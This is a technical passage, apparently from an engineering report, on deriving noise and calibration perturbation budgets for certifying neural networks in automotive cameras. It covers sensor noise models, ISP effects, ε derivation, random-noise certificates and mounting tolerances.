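Heat releases electrons in the sensor even without light. This dark current μI adds μI × t electrons during an exposure of t seconds, and it adds the same number to the variance σd². EMVA used to assume that dark current doubles each time the temperature rises by a fixed amount, but dropped this rule in Release 4 because many modern sensors do not follow it. The procedure now is to measure dark current at six or more temperatures across the camera's operating range, but this is optional, so a compliant datasheet may omit it.

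Suppose the example sensor has a dark current of 20 electrons per second at 25 °C, doubling every 8 °C. In an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, it collects less than one extra electron at 25 °C but about 120 at 85 °C. The dark noise rises from 5 to 12 electrons, and the dark value rises by 3 grey levels at base gain and by 49 at sixteen times that gain. Many cameras subtract the average dark current, which removes the shift in the dark value but not the additional noise.

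Spatial nonuniformity consists of fixed differences between pixels. Offsets differ from pixel to pixel (dark signal nonuniformity, DSNU), and so does sensitivity (photo response nonuniformity, PRNU). With DSNU in electrons and PRNU as a fraction of the signal, the spatial variance is

s² = K² DSNU² + PRNU² (μy − μdark)².

Zhang and colleagues ignore PRNU because it is mostly below 3% of the signal. That may be reasonable for training a denoiser, but at a signal of 252 grey levels, a PRNU of 3% is 7.6 grey levels, about three times the temporal noise at base gain, and even 1% is 2.5 grey levels, about equal to the temporal noise.

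Whether fixed-pattern noise belongs in the budget depends on which cameras the certificate should cover. If it covers only the camera that recorded the nominal input, the pattern adds nothing as long as it stays constant, because the input already contains it. If it covers every vehicle of a given model line, the budget must include the difference between two sensors' patterns. EMVA's figures omit gradual shading across the sensor, because the procedure filters it out to remove the effects of uneven test lighting.

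Release 4 splits the spatial variance into row, column and pixel parts, which distinguishes sensors that have the same total variance but very different patterns. Stripes may affect a network more than scattered differences of the same size, since a filter that averages neighbouring pixels reduces the scattered differences but can leave a stripe intact.

None of these variances describes defective pixels well. EMVA sets no threshold for calling a pixel defective, but requires a histogram showing what percentage of pixels deviate from the mean by more than any given amount. The VPX1081 report counts 665 hot or otherwise bad pixels by its software's default threshold. The camera's dark current varies between pixels with a standard deviation nine times the mean, which suggests that a few hot pixels account for most of this variation. An ε large enough to cover the defective pixels would be far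 too large for all the others. The engineer could instead let a short list of known defective pixels take any value, or rely on the camera to replace their values with an average of their neighbours'.

Some pixels can also fluctuate more than others, as the pixel-by-pixel calibration in *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) shows. The average noise over the sensor then understates the noise of the noisiest pixels.

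### Datasheets and the assembled camera

A datasheet that complies with EMVA 1288 must state which kind of value it gives: the value for a single camera, a typical value, a guaranteed value, or a value guaranteed over the camera's lifetime. The maker chooses the kind and may guarantee some parameters while giving typical values for others. ISO's *Cameras and image sensors used for machine vision applications* (2026), a draft international standard at committee stage in April 2026, also leaves this choice open.

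A budget for a fleet needs guaranteed noise values. If "typical" on a datasheet means the median, half the cameras are noisier than the stated figure, and a value for a single camera applies only to that camera. A guarantee over the camera's lifetime also covers ageing. *Probing microsecond dynamics of disperse nanoparticles at oil-water interfaces* (2025) warns that specification sheets may give optimal or average values, and recommends measuring the camera itself. If the supplier guarantees nothing, the carmaker could measure each camera at the end of the production line. EMVA permits as few as nine exposure levels for this measurement.

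Even a guaranteed value for the sensor chip may leave out noise from the rest of the vehicle. Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto (2020), in *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications*, argue that the dominant noise often comes from surrounding circuits. They covered the lens, added electrical noise of a known frequency to the power supply and measured the stripes that appeared along the image rows. Three runs on an OmniVision OV7955 sensor between 50 Hz and 300 kHz gave nearly the same curve, even though they took the equipment apart before the third. The curve shows which frequencies the sensor is sensitive to, but not how much noise a vehicle's power supply carries at those frequencies, so the budget also needs a measurement in the vehicle.

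*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) lists unstable power and electromagnetic interference among the noise factors from which engineers can derive requirements for automotive cameras. The list is based on practical experience and expert consultation. Engineers can use it as a reminder of what to measure, but it does not give magnitudes.

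In March 2025, IEEE (2025) published IEEE 2020-2024, an image-quality standard for the automotive industry. Imatest's *IEEE 2020* lists seven groups of measurements: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, sharpness (as spatial frequency response), flicker and contrast. The contrast measurements assess whether a camera preserves the difference between two areas, which may matter more for detecting a pedestrian than the noise of any single pixel.

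In *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics*, Skorka and Romanczyk (2022) report that the noise part of the P2020 standard builds mostly on existing camera standards. It adapts their test conditions to fisheye lenses, HDR data of 16 to 32 bits, near-infrared light and a wider temperature range. They extract temporal noise, fixed patterns and photon transfer curves from raw videos of test charts. These measurements are better inputs for a vehicle's perturbation budget than room-temperature figures for an industrial camera. The IEEE Standards Association describes the standard's purpose as providing consistent methods and metrics across the industry, so the engineer still has to turn the measured curves into a perturbation set for the verifier.

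### What the ISP does to the noise

Everything so far concerns raw values, but the network usually receives processed ones. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe the usual processing in an automated vehicle. The sensor chip may already correct defective pixels, compress the range of brightness and remove some noise. The ISP then fills in missing colours, reduces the bit depth, adjusts colour and tone, removes more noise, resizes the image and often compresses it. Many of these steps are specific to the manufacturer, and software may change the exposure and gain from frame to frame.

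Each pixel of a colour sensor records only one colour, and demosaicing estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. As *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) points out, this correlates the noise of nearby pixels and gives alternating pixels different noise levels. In the simplest method, a missing green value is the average of its four green neighbours. If each neighbour has independent noise of 1.8 grey levels, the average has noise of 0.9 grey levels, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise of each neighbour.

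Denoising replaces each pixel with a weighted average of similar pixels, so it reduces the noise by an amount that depends on the scene. Sharpening increases the noise. If the ISP sharpens by adding to each pixel its difference from the mean of its four neighbours, the standard deviation of independent noise roughly doubles.

Gamma correction brightens dark areas by raising each value, on a 0-to-1 scale, to the power 1/γ. If the noise is small, this multiplies its standard deviation by the slope of the curve at that value. With γ = 2.2, the slope is 3.9 at raw value 5 and 0.66 at 128. In the 8-bit example, including a second rounding to whole grey levels, the correction raises the noise of the dark pixel from 0.5 to about 1.9 and lowers the mid-scale noise from 1.8 to about 1.2. The dark pixel is now the noisier one, so a box derived from raw values and applied to the finished image would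 be too narrow for dark pixels. Raw values of 4, 5 and 6 become 39, 43 and 46, so a raw change of one level can become a change of four.

The curve also depends on the purpose of the image. Yoshimura and colleagues chose γ = 5 for their person detector after a rough search. In the example, that would give noise of about 2.2 grey levels for the dark pixel and 0.7 at mid-scale. Some tone-mapping methods also adjust each area according to its surroundings, so two pixels with the same raw value can have different noise in the finished image.

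Lossy compression commonly works on blocks of pixels and rounds the strengths of the patterns in each block. A small disturbance may disappear in the rounding, or it may push one strength to the next rounded value and slightly change the whole block.

Resizing usually reduces noise. Averaging each 2-by-2 block halves noise that is independent between pixels. It reduces row stripes only by a factor of √2 if every row has its own random offset, and not at all if the two averaged rows share an offset, as in the sensor that *HDR-Polar1K* describes.

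The combined effect can be very small. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) estimated that the noise in real images, after processing and downsizing, was less than half the smallest step of the image format, so its baseline simulation leaves noise out. For a camera like that in good light, even ε = 1 might be more than temporal noise requires. The estimate is of little use for a high-gain frame at night, where the noise before processing is several times larger.

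### Deriving a set for the processed image

EMVA's linear release does not apply to cameras that demosaic, denoise or sharpen, because these steps break its assumption that pixels are independent. An engineer can account for the image signal processor (ISP), which performs these steps, by measuring its output, by fitting a noise model to processed images, or by including the ISP in the function that the verifier analyses.

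For the first approach, EMVA (2021) offers a companion standard, Release 4.0 General, which treats the camera as a black box. The tester lights the sensor with a known number of photons and records the mean and variance of the output. The camera may preprocess the image, and noise may be correlated between pixels. This method measures the noise in the grey levels that the network receives, and the tester doesn't need to know the manufacturer's algorithms.

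The black-box method provides no gain K or noise equation, so its results do not extend to unmeasured settings, and the tester must repeat the work for every gain. Noise measured on evenly lit frames may also be too low for a street scene, because a denoiser can smooth a uniform surface heavily but must smooth less near edges and texture to preserve them. The method further assumes that noise is independent between frames, which is false if the ISP averages successive frames. Repeated frames of motionless, realistic scenes would address the problem with uniform surfaces, but they cover only the recorded scenes and light levels.

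Ranjbar Alvar and Bajić (2022), in *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images*, took the second approach. Because parameters measured on raw images no longer hold after processing, they fitted the Poisson-Gaussian model to processed smartphone photographs from 160 scenes, one colour at a time. For some scenes the fit returned negative values for a or b, which the model does not allow.

The gamma example suggests one reason. The model requires the variance to rise with brightness, but after gamma correction it can fall, and a line through such points has a negative slope. Ranjbar Alvar and Bajić avoided the problem by drawing parameters from the distribution across scenes and discarding impossible combinations. This works for generating plausible training images, but a budget needs a bound for a particular camera. The noise can also differ between colours. In one of their generated examples,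 the parameters, on a 0-to-1 scale, correspond to mid-scale noise of about 14 grey levels in red, 8 in blue and 5 in green.

*YOND* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates noise from a single raw image, because laboratory calibration may not apply to a different camera or environment. A vehicle could use such estimates to check whether its camera's noise still matches the calibration. But few real scenes contain areas of perfectly uniform brightness, and texture mistaken for noise makes the estimate too high. *YOND* reduces this error by subtracting the variance of a denoised copy of the image.

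The third approach leaves the noise where the physics describes it. Write r for the raw image and S(r) for a box around it whose widths follow from the central equation. The verifier must then prove that

for all r′ in S(r): class f(ISP(r′)) = class f(ISP(r)).

The proof accounts for the correlations and uneven noise that the ISP creates, because the verifier calculates them instead of relying on a model of the output. Simple demosaicing and resizing are easy to include because they are weighted sums, like the layers of a network. Gamma correction is also easy because its output always increases with its input, so a raw range of 4 to 6 becomes exactly 39 to 46. Adaptive denoising and the rounding in compression are harder, because small input changes can switch the calculation from one case to another.

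*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* mentions earlier verification work, among studies of runway landing and lane tracking, that used a model of how the image forms. This work is a partial precedent because such a model, though not the same as an ISP, also places a physical process in front of the network. The size of the input is a bigger obstacle, since a two-megapixel raw frame has two million values, more than ten times as many as the largest competition instances perturb. The carmaker would also need the ISP's exact algorithm, which suppliers may not disclose.

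Experiments by Yoshimura and colleagues give some support for working on raw images. They trained their person detector on artificially altered images and tested it in very dark, high-contrast or blurred scenes. With a simple gamma curve as the ISP, the detector scored 20.4% when they altered the images after the ISP and 43.3% when they altered them before it. Matching the noise to the sensor raised the score to 45.3%, so most of the gain came from realistic brightness rather than realistic noise. These experiments tested training, not certification, but they suggest that changes applied to the finished image can poorly imitate what a camera produces.

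The third approach gives the best-justified set when the ISP is simple and its algorithm is known. If the ISP is closed, the engineer has to measure its output at every gain the vehicle uses, on both flat and textured scenes. Fitting a model to processed images is mainly useful for filling gaps between those measurements, and only where the fitted curve matches the data.

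## Turning a noise distribution into a radius

A noise measurement gives a standard deviation, but a verifier needs a bounded set of inputs. The normal and Poisson distributions of the camera model have no upper limit, so any bounded set leaves out some frames the camera could produce. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* that methods that bound a network's outputs can hardly handle Gaussian inputs for this reason. The engineer therefore has to choose a miss probability p, the share of frames allowed to have at least one value outside the set, and then make the set just large enough to meet it.

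### From a miss probability to ε

A colour crop of 64 by 64 pixels, perhaps around a traffic sign, has d = 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. Suppose that every value has normally distributed noise with σ = 1.8 grey levels, the mid-scale daytime noise of the example camera, and that the engineer accepts one miss per million frames. At 30 frames per second, that is one miss in about nine hours. A miss is a frame that the certificate does not cover, though the network's answer may still be right.

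One value leaves the range ±ε with probability 2Φ(−ε/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The frame is a miss if any of its d values does so. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound, so

P(miss) ≤ 2dΦ(−ε/σ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to p and solving for ε gives

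ε = σΦ⁻¹(1 − p/(2d)).

In the example, p/(2d) is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which puts the limit at 6.5 standard deviations. That makes ε = 6.5 × 1.8 = 11.7 grey levels, or 12/255 after rounding up. The conventional 8/255 would be too small for this camera because about one frame in ten would contain a value more than eight grey levels from its mean.

The union bound does not require the pixels to be independent, so the result still holds when demosaicing and row stripes correlate them, as long as each value on its own still has normal noise with the stated σ. If the values are independent, the bound exceeds the exact miss probability by less than one part in a million.

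Neither p nor d affects ε very much. Allowing one miss per thousand frames lowers ε to 9.7 grey levels, and allowing one per billion raises it to 13.4. A full colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 500 times as many values as the crop, but raises ε only to 13.3. Errors in σ matter far more. If the true σ is 10% higher than the measured one, an ε of 11.7 gives about 42 misses per million frames instead of one. A modest increase of 10% in ε would guard against this error.

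The assumption of normal tails matters most, and the 100 frames per gain that Yoshimura and colleagues recorded are far too few to test it at 6.5σ. If the noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has a similar shape but thicker tails, the same σ and p would require an ε of 30 grey levels. If only the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives ε = σ√(d/p), which is about 200,000 grey levels, far above the scale's maximum of 255.

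Photon noise itself requires only a small correction. At sixteen times the base gain, a mid-scale pixel collects about 314 electrons, and its noise exceeds +6.5σ roughly seven times as often as a normal curve predicts. Widening the range by a quarter of a standard deviation makes up for this. Hot or flickering pixels could deviate much more.

An ℓ2 radius must cover the Euclidean length of the noise, which is typically √d × σ. For the crop, this is 200 grey levels, or 0.78 on a 0-to-1 scale. With this many independent values, large and small deviations balance out, and the length varies by only about 0.005 from frame to frame. A radius of 0.81 therefore covers all but one frame in a million. Noise shared between pixels makes the length vary more, so this radius, unlike ε, relies on the noise being independent across pixels. The radius also grows with image size. For the full colour frame,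 the typical length is 17.6, far above the radii of 0.5 to 3.0 at which Cohen and colleagues compared their smoothed classifiers.

### A separate width for each value

The same derivation gives a box with a separate limit for each value, in which value i, with standard deviation σᵢ, may change by at most 6.5σᵢ. For the example camera at base gain, the limit is about 3 grey levels for a raw value of 5, 12 for 128 and 17 for 252. At sixteen times that gain, the limits are about 16, 49 and 67. At base gain, a single ε large enough for all three values would be more than five times the limit for the darkest.

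These widths apply to raw values. For a processed image, σᵢ must come from that image.

Li, Chen and colleagues calculate the exact probability of such a box for independent normal noise by multiplying the probabilities that each value stays within its own limits. For correlated noise, they rotate the box to line up with the covariance. This could suit a sensor with row stripes, because a rotated box can limit the offset of a whole row separately from the noise of its pixels. A verifier could get the same effect by treating the 64 row offsets of the crop as extra inputs, each with its own range.

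### Why the ball is harsher than the noise

Even the tightest box contains perturbations that noise will never produce. Take, for example, a linear score, s = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Independent noise changes the score with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared weights. The worst point of the ℓ∞ ball changes it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

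If all the weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂. The worst case is then

(ε/σ)√d = 6.5 × 111 ≈ 720

standard deviations of the score. When every weight is 1/d, for instance, the score is the average brightness of the crop. Noise moves this average by about 0.016 grey levels, while the worst point of the ball moves it by 11.7. Once in a million frames, noise pushes the score up by 4.75 standard deviations or more, so the ball requires a safety margin about 150 times as large as that rare event does. To reach the worst point, the noise would at least need the right sign in every value, and the odds against that are 2¹²²⁸⁸ to one, a number with 3,700 digits.

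The ratio depends on the weights. If the score uses a single pixel, the worst case is 6.5 standard deviations. For the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.81, though, the worst case is about 114 standard deviations whatever the weights.

It also depends on the noise being independent. Suppose all 192 values in each row of the crop share one random offset with the same σ. With equal weights, the score then varies about 14 times as much, and the worst case falls from 720 to 52 standard deviations. If the whole crop brightens and darkens together, as it may under a flickering lamp, the worst case is back to 6.5 standard deviations.

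Correlated noise is the best reason to keep a worst-case set. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses one for event cameras, whose pixels record changes in brightness. It allows any change to at most n pixels and uses no statistical model, because the noise of such sensors is usually structured. A guarantee that assumed independent noise across pixels would fail under the correlated disturbances that occur in practice.

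Experiments with real networks show a similar gap. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks under random noise and under attack. A conventionally trained network for CIFAR-10 kept 97.6% of its correct labels under uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per value, or about 8 grey levels, but its accuracy fell to zero under the strongest attacks. The average also hides more vulnerable images, since about one correctly classified image in ten lost its label in more than 1% of the random trials.

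Training against worst-case perturbations also made the network more robust to random noise, raising the share of labels kept to 99.6%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 95% to 84%. Multiplying the share of labels kept by the clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. At a noise level of 0.03, this is about 93% for conventional training and 84% for worst-case training. At 0.12, or 31 grey levels, it is 45% for conventional training and 80% for worst-case training. Worst-case training is therefore worthwhile for random noise only if the camera is noisy enough, and a daytime crop with σ = 1.8 is well below that level.

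### Certificates for random noise

If the disturbance really is random, an engineer can certify a probability instead of a whole ball. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, do this by sampling. They take the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for a rival class, and compute it for N noisy copies of the input. If the smallest margin is not negative, they conclude that the probability of confusing the two classes is at most q. The conclusion holds with confidence 1 − β, provided that

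N ≥ (2/q)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For q = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁵, this is about 25,000 copies. The number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, and the noise can have any distribution the engineer can sample.

Fewer copies would be enough. If the true probability of an error were above q, the chance of seeing no error in N independent copies would be less than (1 − q)^N. This bound falls below β once N reaches about ln(1/β)/q, which is 11,500 in this case. The same number of copies is enough for all rival classes at once if the engineer checks whether the predicted class changes.

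Anderson and Sojoudi used the method to search for the largest tolerable radius of uniform noise on MNIST digits. They raised the radius when the smallest margin was positive and lowered it when that margin was negative, drawing new samples each time. For a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the radius at q = 0.001 was 0.569, averaged over ten images. The worst-case radius for the same network was 0.0096, about 59 times smaller. Part of that gap may come from bound propagation, the worst-case algorithm, which can underestimate the true radius.

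They also compared their method with the earlier method PROVEN, which first bounds the margin by a linear function of the input and then calculates how often that function could become negative. PROVEN certified a radius of only 0.0129 for this network. Its linear bounds have to hold for every input in the ball, so it retains most of the conservatism of worst-case verification. For purely linear classifiers, where the bounds are exact, the two methods gave much closer results. Their sampling method took longer at this setting, 535 seconds against 67 for PROVEN.

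Many driving networks return numbers rather than classes, and for these the other method of 2020 is more useful. In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) find a region of the output space that contains the network's output with probability at least 1 − q, and check at the same time whether the region is safe. The user picks a family of shapes described by m numbers, such as an ellipse with a fixed outline whose centre and size can change. An optimiser then looks for the member of the family that contains all N sampled outputs and stays as far inside the safe region as possible. A penalty on size keeps the shape from growing without need. The required number of samples becomes

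N ≥ (2/q)(ln(1/β) + m).

In their example, a small network had two outputs and five inputs with uniform noise of ±0.1. With q = 0.1, β = 10⁻⁵ and m = 3, they needed 291 samples, and each optimisation took about 15 seconds on a laptop. All the resulting ellipses lay within the safe region.

Fitting the circle and checking its safety together can prevent false alarms. In another example, every possible output of the network was safe, but the smallest circle around the sampled outputs extended into the unsafe region. An engineer who fitted that circle first and then checked it would have wrongly doubted the network's safety. The joint method chose a larger circle that stayed within the safe region. For a lane-keeping network, the safe region could be the label's position plus or minus the tolerance Δ.

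Since both methods need only samples, they could use recorded noise instead of a noise model. A camera filming a motionless scene at 30 frames per second records 25,000 frames in 14 minutes. Running the network on these frames would test it against that sensor's stripes, correlations and odd pixels, without assuming a distribution for them. But the frames would have to be independent, and the result would apply only to that scene and light level.

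### Newer methods

More recent methods try to calculate the probability with fewer or no samples. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) extends branch-and-bound to random inputs. The algorithm splits a ReLU into its negative and non-negative cases, computes linear bounds for each, and adds up the probabilities of the cases in which the output is acceptable. It keeps splitting until the total is clearly above or below a threshold. In theory, this always ends with the right answer for ReLU networks. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each case's probability by sampling, and the confidence in the answer was above 99.99% for over 99.5% of the solved problems.

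With a limit of 120 seconds per problem, the better of their two variants for convolutional networks decided every problem for the smallest such CIFAR-10 network but only a third of those for the largest. The noise was very weak: they set its strength so that 99.7% of it fell within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.01. This corresponds to a σ of about 0.04 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The example camera has about 40 times as much noise by day. They also used a threshold of 95% and checked each image against one randomly chosen wrong label.

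Li, Chen and colleagues divide the input space into boxes, use a conventional verifier to mark each box as safe, unsafe or undecided, and add up the probabilities of the boxes in each category. The total for the safe boxes is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. For one network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs, the method took 47 seconds to show that the probability was between 98.5% and 100%. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between the bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. They acknowledge that the number of boxes still grows rapidly as inputs are added (the curse of dimensionality), which rules out using the method on a crop with 12,288 values.

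*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the whole output distribution, but leaves larger networks to future work. Sampling is still the practical choice for images. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies conformal inference, which derives its guarantee from the ranking of sampled results, to networks that label every pixel of Cityscapes street scenes.

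Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also treat the network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise to a whole test set many times and report the mean squared error that the network stays below in 95% of the trials. This bounds the average error over the test set, so a few badly affected images could go unnoticed. They increase the noise in steps, from zero up to the standard deviation of each feature. The resulting curve shows how quickly a network deteriorates, and an engineer with a measured σ could read off the matching point.

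### What a random-noise certificate gives up

A certificate for a ball holds for every noise distribution inside the ball, while a certificate for random noise holds only for the distribution that was sampled or modelled, which is a strict condition in high dimensions. If σ is 2% higher than assumed, the typical noise length of the crop rises from 0.78 to 0.80, an increase of three times the normal variation in that length. The noise in most frames would then clearly not match the assumed distribution. The network might perform just as well, but the proof would no longer apply. With the ℓ∞ budget, the same 2% error only raises the miss rate from one to about 2.3 per million frames, and the certificate remains valid for all the others.

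The probabilities that researchers certify are also far from what a vehicle needs. With q = 0.001, the certificate would permit a wrong answer every 33 seconds at 30 frames per second. A threshold of 95% would permit more than one per second. For q = 10⁻⁶ and β = 10⁻⁵, the direct calculation requires 11.5 million noisy copies of every nominal input. A computer that classifies 10,000 crops per second would need about 19 minutes per input, which is feasible for hundreds of inputs but not for millions.

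A random-noise certificate also doesn't protect against attackers, because an attacker doesn't draw perturbations from the sensor's noise distribution. It is still the better match for temporal noise alone, provided that the engineer has checked the noise on the actual camera. Requiring a certificate for the whole ball could mean rejecting a network, or accepting a less accurate one, because of noise patterns that would not occur in the lifetime of any fleet. If the noise correlations are unknown, a certificate for the ball or box is safer.

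### The smoothing σ is not the sensor's σ

The σ in randomised smoothing is easy to confuse with the camera's, but the designer chooses it, and none of the choices described here involves a sensor. *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, 2021) describes the smoothing σ as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) refers to noise from a predefined distribution. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) picks a different σ for each input from a list of allowed values, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) shapes the noise to get better certificates.

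If the smoothing σ equals the camera's, the certificate does not cover the camera's own noise. With 100,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of at most 3.8σ, while the noise in the crop has a typical length of 111σ. At σ = 1.8 grey levels, or 0.007 on the 0-to-1 scale, the certified radius is at most 0.027 and the noise length is 0.78. Reaching the required radius of 0.81 takes a smoothing σ of at least 0.21, or 54 grey levels, which is thirty times the camera's noise.

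The same applies to networks that return numbers. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive the radius

R = σ√(ln(1 + Δ²/C)),

where Δ is the tolerance on the output and C is the variance of the original network's output under the added noise. If Δ equals one standard deviation of that output, R is 0.83σ. They get larger radii by also estimating how steeply the averaged output changes, but σ remains a design choice.

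Nor does a noisy camera smooth the network for free, because it supplies only one noisy copy of each frame.

### The nominal input is noisy too

The 12/255 budget applies when the certificate is centred on a noise-free image. If the nominal input is a recorded frame, the relevant standard deviation is √2σ, which raises ε from 12/255 to 17/255.

If the later frames come from another camera of the same model, the fixed patterns of the two sensors no longer cancel. Suppose pixel sensitivity varies by 1%, which adds a standard deviation of 1.3 grey levels per camera at mid-scale. The difference then has a standard deviation of 3.1 grey levels, and ε becomes 21.

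| Nominal input | Standard deviation of the difference | ε for one miss in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free image | 1.8 | 12 |
| One frame from the same camera | 2.5 | 17 |
| One frame from another camera | 3.1 | 21 |

The miss probability in the last row is easy to misread because temporal noise changes with every frame but the fixed pattern does not. In a camera with one unusually sensitive pixel, the noise may exceed the budget in nearly every frame, while in most other cameras it never does. For a fleet, it would be clearer to report the share of cameras the budget covers separately from the share of frames it covers on those cameras.

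If the scene is motionless, averaging frames to produce the nominal input reduces the problem. Averaging 100 frames, which take just over three seconds to record, lowers the standard deviation of the difference to 1.81 and returns ε to 12. The certificate is then centered on an image with less noise than any the network receives in operation, which is acceptable because the noisy frames still lie within the set around it.

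Noise in the nominal input also affects a box with a separate width for each pixel, because the engineer calculates each width from the pixel's recorded value. At sixteen times the gain, a pixel that should read 5 above dark may read 0 in one frame, which makes its calculated width almost a fifth too small. Averaging helps here too, or the engineer can set a minimum width for dark pixels.

### Testing coverage on recordings

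All these radii come from a noise model. To test whether real frames stay within them, the engineer parks the vehicle in front of a motionless scene under steady light, records many frames, and counts those in which any value lies outside the set around the nominal input. The fraction of frames that stay inside the set estimates its coverage for sensor noise. The recordings must be separate from those used to estimate σ or choose ε. If the test fails and the engineer widens the set, the next test needs new recordings.

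Suppose the true miss probability is p. The chance of seeing no miss in N independent frames is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. If the engineer sees no misses, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/N. Ten thousand frames, less than six minutes of recording, support a claim of at most one miss in 3,300 frames. A claim of at most one in a million needs three million frames, or 28 hours. If one miss occurs, the bound rises to 4.7/N, and the same claim needs 4.7 million frames.

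Consecutive frames are not independent, however. They share a temperature, a gain setting and a light level, some pixels flicker over many frames, and an ISP that averages successive frames correlates their noise. In the extreme case, either all the frames in a recording stay inside the set or all of them leave it. Three million frames in 3,000 recordings would then count as only 3,000 observations and support a claim of one in a thousand. Many short recordings on different days and with different cameras are more informative than one long recording.

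Each operating condition also needs a separate test, because a camera whose noise stays within the budget on a cool day may exceed it on a hot night. With ten gain settings and three temperatures, showing that the noise exceeds the budget in fewer than one frame in a million for each combination would take about five weeks of continuous recording, even if all the frames were independent.

The individual values can provide earlier evidence about the tails. If the noise is normal, about seven values in every 1,000 frames of the crop should deviate by more than 5σ. Seventy such values would show that the tails are too thick for a normal distribution, and their positions would show whether a few bad pixels are responsible. A count near seven would make the normal model more plausible at 6.5σ, but going from 5σ to 6.5σ is still an extrapolation.

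A claim of one miss in ten thousand frames takes only 30,000 independent frames to test, or 17 minutes per condition. Its ε is 10.4 grey levels, compared with 11.7 for one in a million, so the stricter budget adds little to the radius but makes the test a hundred times longer. A reasonable compromise is to build the set for one in a million, test it to one in ten thousand, and state that the remaining factor of a hundred depends on the assumed shape of the tails.

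## Camera mounting and calibration tolerances

Sensor noise changes pixel values without moving the image, but a slight turn of the camera on its mount shifts the whole image. A pixel at the border of a traffic sign can then change from dark to bright. A perturbation budget for such movements has to start from calibration data in degrees and centimetres.

### What calibration estimates

Intrinsic calibration estimates the camera's focal length f in pixels, the principal point (x_c, y_c) where the optical axis meets the image, and the lens distortion. Extrinsic calibration estimates the camera's position and orientation relative to the vehicle or another sensor. Together, these estimates predict the pixel where any point in space should appear.

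Engineers usually calibrate with a printed target whose corner positions they know. The reprojection error is the typical distance, in pixels, between the corners in the image and the positions that the calibrated model predicts. This error can be small even when the estimated camera angle is wrong. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 9-pixel error in the principal point looks almost the same near the image centre as a 0.5° yaw error, so the two can offset each other in the fit. Repeating the calibration with the target in new positions shows how much the estimates scatter, but it does not reveal an error that all the repetitions share.

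For a fleet, the engineer also needs to know how much cameras and mounts differ when they leave the factory (the production tolerance) and how much they drift in service. *RoboCap* (2026) has data on both, though for head-worn cameras. Focal lengths across the fleet, which uses two types of lens, ranged from 590 to 630 pixels. If the maker had assumed 610 for every unit, a point 300 pixels from the image centre could have been 10 pixels off. Calibrating each unit removes this error, but the factory calibrates at room temperature, and heat and mechanical stress degrade the calibration in use. In 150 deployed devices, the angular drift between cameras followed a Gaussian centred on 0°, and correcting the rotation alone removed it.

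A carmaker would need the same kind of histogram for its own mounts, but recent vehicle studies provide less information. *MambaFusion* (2026) calls 0.5° a realistic drift for deployed vehicles, but takes this figure from earlier work. *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (2026) simulates drift of up to 5° and 0.5 m rather than measuring it. *MamV2XCalib* (2025) reports an average error of 0.63°, with a standard deviation of 0.32°, after automatic calibration of roadside cameras. None of these papers gives a distribution of mounting errors across production cars, so the 0.5° in the following examples is only a plausible order of magnitude.

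### From degrees and centimetres to pixels

A yaw of angle ψ moves the image centre by f tan ψ, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 pixels, a yaw of 0.5° moves it by 8.7 pixels. A sideways shift of t metres moves an object at distance Z by ft/Z, so at the same focal length a shift of 10 cm moves an object 20 m away by 5 pixels. Some other changes do not move the centre and mainly affect the edges of the image.

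| Change (f = 1,000 pixels) | Movement at the image centre | Movement 640 pixels to the side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° yaw | 9 | 12 |
| 0.5° pitch | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5° roll | 0 | 6 |
| 10 cm sideways, object at 20 m | 5 | 5 |
| 10 cm forwards, object at 20 m | 0 | 3 |
| 1% error in focal length | 0 | 6 |

Rotating the camera moves near and far objects equally in the image, while shifting it sideways moves distant objects less. A yaw of 0.5° and a shift of 10 cm have the same effect at 11.5 m, and beyond that the yaw matters more. A mount is unlikely to slip by as much as 10 cm, and a 1 cm slip moves an object at 20 m by only half a pixel, so rotation will dominate the budget for most traffic signs.

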